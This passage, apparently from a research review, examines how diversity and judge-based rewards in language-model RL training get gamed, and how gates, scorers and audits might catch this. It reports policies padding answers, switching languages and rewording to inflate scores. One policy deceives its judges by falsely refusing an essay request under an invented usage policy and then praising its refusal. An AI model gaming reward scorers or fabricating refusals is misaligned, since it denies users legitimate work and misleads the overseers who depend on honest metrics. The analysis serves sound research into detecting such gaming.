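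*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) addresses the last issue by drawing exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each of two trained policies. It removes the final answers, then groups the solutions with a fixed embedding model instead of an LLM judge. On held-out pairs labeled by two mathematical annotators, the grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. This is more encouraging than Lee and colleagues' results for embedding distance, perhaps because a measure that only sorts solutions into groups can ignore small distances. Neither policy was trained on this measure, so the figures don't show that it would resist gaming if used as a reward.

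### Whether a policy can fool the held-out judge too

The case against Lee and colleagues' judge reward depends on a held-out judge, which could also have weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how well such a check works for general answer quality. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, which ran from 0 to 9. They then trained policies using the smaller judges' scores as rewards and used the large model to grade the policies' answers.

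Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Policies trained on the immediate judges soon earned nearly full marks from those judges, but their scores from the large model eventually collapsed. Training with a larger immediate judge only delayed the collapse. Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving under both their training judge and the large model, which looks like real improvement because the large model was not used as the training judge.

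Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to deceive both judges. When asked for an essay on habits, it refused, invented a usage policy that banned exactly that request, added a marker suggesting the answer had ended, and then praised its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected. Rewriting the large model's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it.

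The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge with no role in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of the reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above several much stronger models. The other two policies did much worse on this benchmark, so the deception doesn't always transfer to an unrelated judge.

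The small reasoning judges had been trained on the large model's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained small judges without it, the policies got undeserved high scores only from the small judge, and the large one scored them low. Judges that are similar therefore seem more likely to share an exploitable weakness, so a held-out judge from the same family would be a poor check.

Agreement on ordinary text didn't predict which judges would fail. A 14-billion-parameter immediate judge scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the large model, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. When the large model graded the policies, scores collapsed for those trained on the immediate judge, while those trained on the reasoning judge scored highly, in at least one case by deception. The 85% agreement between GPT-5.2 and people on mathematics solutions is similarly weak evidence of how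 a policy trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts would behave.

A fall under a held-out judge is therefore more informative than a rise. If the policy had learned an exploit that also worked on GPT-5.2 in Lee and colleagues' runs, coverage should have risen, so the drop to 1.43–1.50 is hard to explain that way. Had coverage risen, a person would have had to read the solutions to rule out such an exploit. A false refusal would earn nothing in mathematics, because the answer has to be correct, but a correct solution can still include a sentence meant to persuade the judge that its method is original.

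Training on a judge doesn't always lead to deception. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, used an LLM judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings. For less common occasions, such as a friend's new car, human experts rated 53.8% of the original model's greetings as excellent and 92.4% of the trained model's. The judge rated 52.8% and 93.4% as excellent, so its results remained close to the experts' after the policy had trained on it. However, the task was narrow, and the judge scored the quality of each greeting separately, so a policy could score well by writing nearly the same excellent greeting every time.

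### What would reconcile the results

The results may conflict less than they seem to. By the measures that favor Poly-EPO and the uniqueness-aware method, Lee and colleagues' 1/n run would count as a modest success. It beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points on pass@1 and 1.8 on pass@32, and the in-loop judge counted just as many approaches. Only the held-out judge's count showed a loss. Nobody has reported such a count for the other two methods, so their policies could have the same problem.

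The form of the reward is the most plausible explanation for why some methods worked better than others. Orney and colleagues' weak baseline resembles the 1/n run. Both add a bonus for rare clusters to the correctness reward, and neither seems to have widened the policy's search. The baseline also gave its bonus to wrong answers. The two more successful methods change how GRPO assigns credit, although Poly-EPO still gives a large reward when the judge's verdict is mistaken.

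The judge's strength explains less. Poly-EPO improved pass@k with the smallest judge of the three, while Lee and colleagues' judge was nearly nine times as large as Poly-EPO's. The policy's capability could matter more, because a model that can carry out several methods can earn the reward without disguising one method as several. Lee and colleagues tested their judge reward only on a 3-billion-parameter policy, and they note that larger models may behave differently. Longer training, by contrast, could increase gaming. Lee and colleagues' runs stopped at 100 steps, while some of the policies in Liu and colleagues' study took 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores from the large model rose sharply.

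The most direct test would be to train one policy with each form of reward, using the same judge and problems, and compare equal numbers of correct solutions. A held-out judge from another family could sort the solutions, and people could check a sample. Lee and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-5.2 sort one policy's solutions to 150 problems at about $7, so sorting the solutions of the existing Poly-EPO and uniqueness-aware policies would be a cheap start. If their coverage were higher than plain GRPO's, the failure of the 3-billion-parameter runs would look like a problem with the added bonus. If it were lower, the gains in pass@k would have to come from something other than new approaches.

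## Whether safeguards around the score prevent gaming

The third view is that every scorer has errors a policy can exploit, so whether gaming occurs depends mostly on the rules around the scorer: which answers can earn the diversity reward, how much weight that reward has relative to quality, and what else the developer checks. DQO gives this view some support. Its policy got around a similarity check meant to stop padding, but the padding ended once a reward model graded the whole answer.

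MoDA, the training method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, is the most complete attempt to build such rules. The researchers also trained versions without some of them, so we can see what the rules achieve.

### How MoDA decides which answers earn credit

MoDA works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores their quality.
2. During training, the policy answers each prompt six times, under system prompts that run from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
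3. The reward model scores the six answers, and the algorithm compares each score with a threshold calculated from the five earlier ones.
4. An answer that reaches the threshold earns credit for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. An answer below it earns no diversity credit.
5. Penalties apply to answers that are too long, switch languages, break the format or mention the role label.
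6. GRPO compares the six totals and updates the policy.

The threshold for a prompt is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest of the five original scores, and $\alpha$ is a setting. A prompt that the original model handled badly therefore gets a lower threshold. Suppose the five scores run from 2 to 8 and average 5. With $\alpha=0.5$ the threshold is 3.5, so an answer can be clearly worse than the original model's average and still earn diversity credit.

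The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = \lambda_q\,\mu\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_i-\tau}{\sigma}\right)+\lambda_d\,g_i\,D_i^{\text{near}}+\text{penalties}$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer's quality score, $g_i$ is 1 if that score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ depends on the spread of the original scores. The quality term levels off at $\lambda_q\mu$, however good the answer is.

With the paper's settings, diversity counts for far more than quality once an answer has passed the quality threshold. The quality weight is $\lambda_q=1$, the diversity weight is $\lambda_d=100$, and the threshold $\mu$ appears to be 0.5. The largest possible gain in quality above the threshold is therefore worth 0.5, the same as an increase of 0.005 in distance. In the quadratic example, the padded answer's nearest-neighbor distance of 0.15 would earn 15 points and the factoring answer's 0.06 would earn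 6, provided both passed. The length penalty starts only at 512 tokens, so the paragraph about sailing probably wouldn't trigger it. MoDA would stop this padding only if it lowered the reward model's score for the answer below the threshold.

The roles are also a safeguard because they limit the extra variety to prompts that mention a role. A user who wants one good answer can leave the role out and get the model's standard behavior.

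### Training without the safeguards

The researchers trained several versions of the language model Qwen3-8B with the reasoning it writes before an answer switched off. The table shows average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, without and with a role in the prompt. Distance is the mean cosine distance among ten answers to open-ended prompts from the Infinite-Chat collection.

| Reward | Accuracy, no role | Accuracy, with roles | Mean cosine distance |
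|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with roles, no training | 62.9 | 56.6 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2 | 61.8 | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1 | 10.7 | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × diversity | 67.4 | 68.0 | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 64.5 | 5.7 | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 61.6 | 5.4 | 0.970 |
| MoDA | 73.2 | 71.6 | 0.257 |

Training on diversity alone produced the greatest distance but severely reduced the model's accuracy on prompts that contained a role. Adding a quality reward without a gate worked when diversity had a weight of 1 but failed at 10. MoDA, which uses a gate, gives diversity a weight of 100 and still maintained 71.6% accuracy with roles, so the gate made a large difference.

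Compared with simple addition at a weight of 1, though, MoDA gained only 0.05 in distance and 3.6 points in accuracy with roles. The researchers tried no weight between 1 and 10, and one of those might have done as well. A gate's main advantage may be that the developer doesn't have to search for it. (MoDA's distance reached 0.482 in the main experiment, probably because that run trained for twice as long.)

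Without the language penalty, quality also dropped in some cases because the policy mixed languages, although the paper gives no figures. GLM-4-9B, another model the researchers trained, switched languages so often that they raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 or 100 (the paper gives both numbers). A policy also gamed Darling's 4-gram score by changing language. MoDA's embedding model, MiniLM, was trained mainly on English text, so it offers little protection against this.

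### Reading the results as an audit

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports each policy's embedding distance, which is close to what the policy was rewarded for, and uses a separate classifier, which the paper calls a discriminator, to estimate how often two answers differ in concept. On most tasks it also reports a quality score. Readers can therefore check whether these measurements moved together.

One of the tasks, HypoBench, asks for scientific hypotheses. Each cell shows the original model, then the MoDA policy.

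| Model and task | Cosine distance | Discriminator | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NoveltyBench | 0.224, 0.470 | 0.493, 0.537 | 4.58, 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, Infinite-Chat | 0.136, 0.909 | 0.400, 0.600 | – |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, NoveltyBench | 0.258, 0.800 | 0.510, 0.589 | 4.90, 3.39 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, HypoBench | 0.164, 0.875 | 0.399, 0.579 | 3.93, 3.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HypoBench | 0.207, 0.324 | 0.469, 0.410 | 3.60, 3.65 |
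| GLM-4-9B, NoveltyBench | 0.408, 0.521 | 0.544, 0.502 | 4.14, 2.70 |

All three measures improved in the first row, as a developer would hope. With thinking switched on, distance rose much further, but quality on NoveltyBench fell by almost a third. The benchmark's quality measure is meant to reward several distinct good answers, so more variety should have raised the quality score if each answer had stayed as good.

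The distance of 0.909 on Infinite-Chat may mean that many of the answers drifted off topic. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues measured a similar distance for news stories mixed with scientific abstracts, though perhaps with a different embedding model. Ten answers to one question should have more in common than such a mix.

It is tempting to read the discriminator's smaller rise, from 0.400 to 0.600, as a sign that most of the gain was false. But the discriminator's scale is compressed. The collapsed diversity-only model scored just 0.656, so 0.600 is already about 78% of the way from the original model to that one. Cosine distance went about 90% of the way. (The collapsed model had thinking switched off, so the comparison is rough.)

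The discriminator is also a poor independent check, because it starts from sentence embeddings and gave its highest score to a model that answered almost nothing correctly. Its training labels came from a model that tests whether one text implies another. Two answers were labeled the same only if each implied the other, so answers that recommend the same book for different reasons would usually be labeled different.

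The Infinite-Chat results include no direct measure of quality. The paper instead uses average accuracy on the general benchmarks without a role, which rose from 75.8% to 76.8% with thinking on. That accuracy can't show whether quality held up when the model was given a role, because the diversity-only model kept 61.1% accuracy without a role but fell to 10.7% with one. On HypoBench, where a language model scored the diverse answers themselves, quality fell only slightly, so the thinking policy probably hadn't collapsed. But novelty makes up a third of that score, so higher novelty could have hidden some loss of clarity or plausibility.

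A fixed style for each role, such as always writing numbered steps, would not explain the high distance. The ten answers came from six roles, so if answers from the same role were alike, the effective number of different answers would be at most about 5.7. The paper reports 9.04, although this figure, like the distance, is calculated from embeddings.

GLM-4-9B shows gaming more clearly. Its distance rose while the discriminator and quality scores both fell. The policy exploited the gate, which is also a learned scorer. The reward model that controlled the gate favored long answers, so the policy learned to open with phrases such as "As a model...". Removing these openings raised the quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the original model's 4.14.

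The printed examples show both real gains and drift from the prompt. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model, and this count doesn't depend on embeddings. When the prompt asked for the name of one rum cocktail, the original model alternated between the piña colada and the margarita. MoDA's six roles gave six different drinks, but one answer included a legend about a ghost ship, and another included a speech by an archivist in an invented world.

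### Multiplying, adding and gating

Darling multiplies quality by diversity instead of using a separate gate. In mathematics this has the same effect as a gate, but on open-ended prompts an answer can make up for lower quality with higher diversity. For example, an answer with quality 0.5 and diversity 1.0 earns more than one with quality 0.8 and diversity 0.5.

Li and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, after putting both on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The results were close:

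| Reward | Distinct answers out of ten | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| Quality + diversity | 5.23 | 53.2% | 69.2% |
| Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

They chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't need rescaling or a weight. Addition failed in MoDA's experiments. The difference in results may come from rescaling, since those runs used raw weights, but the scorers also differed.

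*Forty Shades of Blue* includes policies trained with Darling for comparison. On PreScience, a task of proposing follow-up research, the Darling policy trained on MoDA's data had its cosine distance rise from 0.155 to 0.541, while its quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. Multiplying quality by diversity evidently didn't protect quality there, although a rival team ran the comparison and may not have tuned Darling as carefully as its own method.

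*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates these formulas and finds that added bonuses are extremely sensitive to scale, and that multiplying each answer's reward by its own diversity can rank policies in the wrong order.

A small example shows how the wrong order can arise. Suppose a prompt has a good answer of quality 1 and a mediocre one of quality 0.5, and the policy gives the good one with probability $p$. In a large group, a good answer differs from a share $1-p$ of the others, and a mediocre one from a share $p$. The average product is

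$$p\,(1-p)\cdot 1 + (1-p)\,p\cdot 0.5 = 1.5\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.135 whether the policy gives the good answer 90% or 10% of the time. Instead multiplying the group's average quality by the share of pairs that differ gives the first policy 0.171 and the second 0.099, which ranks them correctly. Poly-EPO's reward has this group-level form.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives theoretical support for gating. It models GRPO with groups of eight, combining a main reward with a down-weighted auxiliary one. No small weight on the auxiliary reward is safe under all the conditions it considers, while its gated alternative reaches the intended behavior from every starting point. *GARDO* (2025) uses a similar safeguard in image generation, multiplying diversity into the advantage of high-quality images only, so that a model can't gain by producing strange ones.

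### DIVER's rule for correct answers

When the task has checkable answers, a developer can give the diversity bonus only to correct ones. DIVER does this with its capped bonus and also reduces the bonus's weight during training. The weight starts at 0.1 and the cap is 0.65, so the weighted bonus never exceeds 0.065, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

In an experiment where wrong answers could also earn the diversity bonus, the policy collected it by writing longer and longer responses, and test accuracy fell badly. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore accuracy. Restricting the bonus to correct answers avoided both problems, which is good evidence that the choice of which answers can earn the bonus matters more than a penalty for one symptom.

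Shrinking the weight probably helps less than it seems to, because DIVER keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When all eight answers are correct, this division cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 produces practically the same advantages as a weight of 0.1. Shrinking the weight therefore helps only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

The cap doesn't have this weakness, because answers that have reached it earn no extra bonus for differing more. In one test, DIVER's answers averaged 0.702 in textual diversity, which is above the cap, so many of them could probably have earned the full bonus.

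Hu and colleagues also prove that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, using a standard result about rewards that depend on the change from one step to the next. But over a whole answer, those changes add up to the answer's full diversity score. Two correct answers that tied before the bonus no longer tie if one has more unusual wording, so the theorem doesn't rule out surface variation.

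### Good answers that differ only on the surface

A gate that removes bad answers also removes some of the worst scoring errors, which occur on those answers. For example, nonsense can have a high embedding distance, but this no longer matters once nonsense can't earn diversity credit.

A paraphrase of a good answer is also good, so it passes any quality threshold, isn't unusually long, and stays in the right language. Even with DIVER's correctness rule, Lee and colleagues' policies ended up using fewer approaches, whether the diversity bonus came from a formula or an LLM judge.

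Safeguards therefore change which exploit is easiest, much as a better scorer does. They remove the gain from gibberish and wrong answers, but not from rewording, rearranged algebra or mild padding. The third view is right about the failures that ruin a model, but it is much less convincing about the failure in which the model stays accurate and the new variety is worthless, because only the scorer can distinguish a new idea from a new presentation of an old one.

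### Scorers that ignore wording by design

Some tasks allow a narrower scorer that doesn't judge meaning. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2026) uses JPlag, a program universities run to detect copied code. JPlag compares program structure and mostly ignores variable names, comments and layout. In one of the paper's examples, two functions that differ mainly in their variable names have a JPlag similarity of 1.00 but a word overlap of only 0.45.

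One experiment added JPlag diversity to a reward for passing tests and credited each program with its effect on the group's diversity. The table shows averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and TACO, a set of competition problems. The comparison method, PKPO, has no diversity score and credits a program when the group would have had no correct solution without it.

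| Task and reward | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, tests only | 72.3 | 82.7 | 87.3 | 0.31 |
| MBPP, PKPO | 79.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 0.47 |
| MBPP, tests + JPlag | 89.8 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 0.77 |
| TACO, tests only | 25.2 | 40.8 | 51.2 | 0.37 |
| TACO, PKPO | 20.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 | 0.45 |
| TACO, tests + JPlag | 26.5 | 46.7 | 59.0 | 0.63 |

Fooling JPlag doesn't help a policy pass more tests, so the gains in accuracy are meaningful, though incomplete tests may accept some faulty programs. The method has no gate, so a suitable scorer and a sensible way of assigning credit can apparently prevent much of the gaming without one. Correctness still has to be part of the reward, because the programs soon stopped working when Le Bronnec and colleagues trained on JPlag diversity alone.

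In shorter runs on MBPP, they replaced JPlag with a score based on code embeddings. With that reward, most measures, including the embedding score itself, were no higher than with training on tests alone. A simple count of different words did better.

It is unknown how many of the programs used different algorithms. Le Bronnec and colleagues found no sign of padding, since programs stayed about as long as before. But in one run of a larger model on MBPP, JPlag diversity reached 0.93, so an average pair of programs had almost no structure in common. That is surprising for tasks as small as finding the largest value in a list. The researchers acknowledge that JPlag can give a low similarity score to two programs that use the same algorithm, so the policy may have learned to rearrange code.

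Comparing what programs do avoids this problem. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) runs all the candidate programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so renaming or rearranging code doesn't change the result. But two correct programs for a fully specified task give the same outputs even if one sorts a list and the other searches it. Comparing outputs therefore measures variety well when several outputs are acceptable, but it can't count the different methods that produce the same output.

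*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to failures. It groups wrong mathematics answers by their final number and failed programs by their Python error type. On four coding benchmarks, this improved the average score by 1.45 points over a strong version of GRPO. Rewording an answer does not change its group, but the groups measure variety among mistakes, which is only indirectly related to variety among good answers.

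### Combining scorers, or retraining them

Several scorers should be harder to game than one if they make different mistakes. If the reward is the lowest of their scores, an exploit has to work on all of them, whereas an exploit that works on only one still raises an average. A developer could also collect the policy's latest answers, have people label the pairs that the scorer rates as different, and retrain the scorer on those labels. No published work seems to have tested either idea properly for diversity rewards.

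The closest example of an ensemble is a version of DIVER that combines textual and equation diversity. It averaged 43.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for textual diversity alone and 43.0% for equation diversity alone. Combining the two probably adds little protection against gaming, because rearranging an equation can raise both scores.

Retraining corrects the scorer on the text the policy now produces. But each new scorer has new errors, and the policy can shift to exploit them before the next round of labels. Whether this process converges would depend on how quickly the developer can label new examples.

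### Checks that would expose gaming

The experiments suggest that the most useful check on an apparent rise in diversity is a different kind of scorer from the one in the reward. Hu and colleagues defend DIVER's textual and equation scores by showing that these scores rank four training methods in much the same order as two embedding measures do. This agreement is weak evidence because rewording raises all of those scores. An LLM judge from another model family would be more informative, as would a program that extracts the shade of blue or the name of the book.

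If the second scorer is a judge, its prompt should make the verdict easy to inspect. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* prompts its judge to list short names for the distinct approaches in each set, so a person can check whether two names describe the same method. It also instructs the judge not to count random guesses or incoherent reasoning as new approaches.

People should also label answers from late in training. One way is to take 100 pairs of answers that the scorer called different at the start of training and 100 from the end, mix them, and have people label them without knowing which set each pair came from. Suppose people agree with the scorer on 85 of the early pairs but only 60 of the late ones. That difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Annotators make mistakes, but their mistakes would affect both sets.

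The developer should then split the gain into variation within approaches and variation across them, as Lee and colleagues did, to see where it came from. The developer should also separate out wrong answers, because a model that fails in many ways can look varied. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) recalculates diversity among correct answers only, for problems with at least two.

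Quality checks have to cover the whole answer and use the same prompts that produce the variety. MoDA's diversity-only model would have passed a test without roles, and the DQO policy that appended a second word problem would have passed any test of its final answer. A simple test for padding is to cut each response after the part that answers the prompt and recalculate the diversity score. If most of the gain disappears, it came from material that the prompt didn't request.
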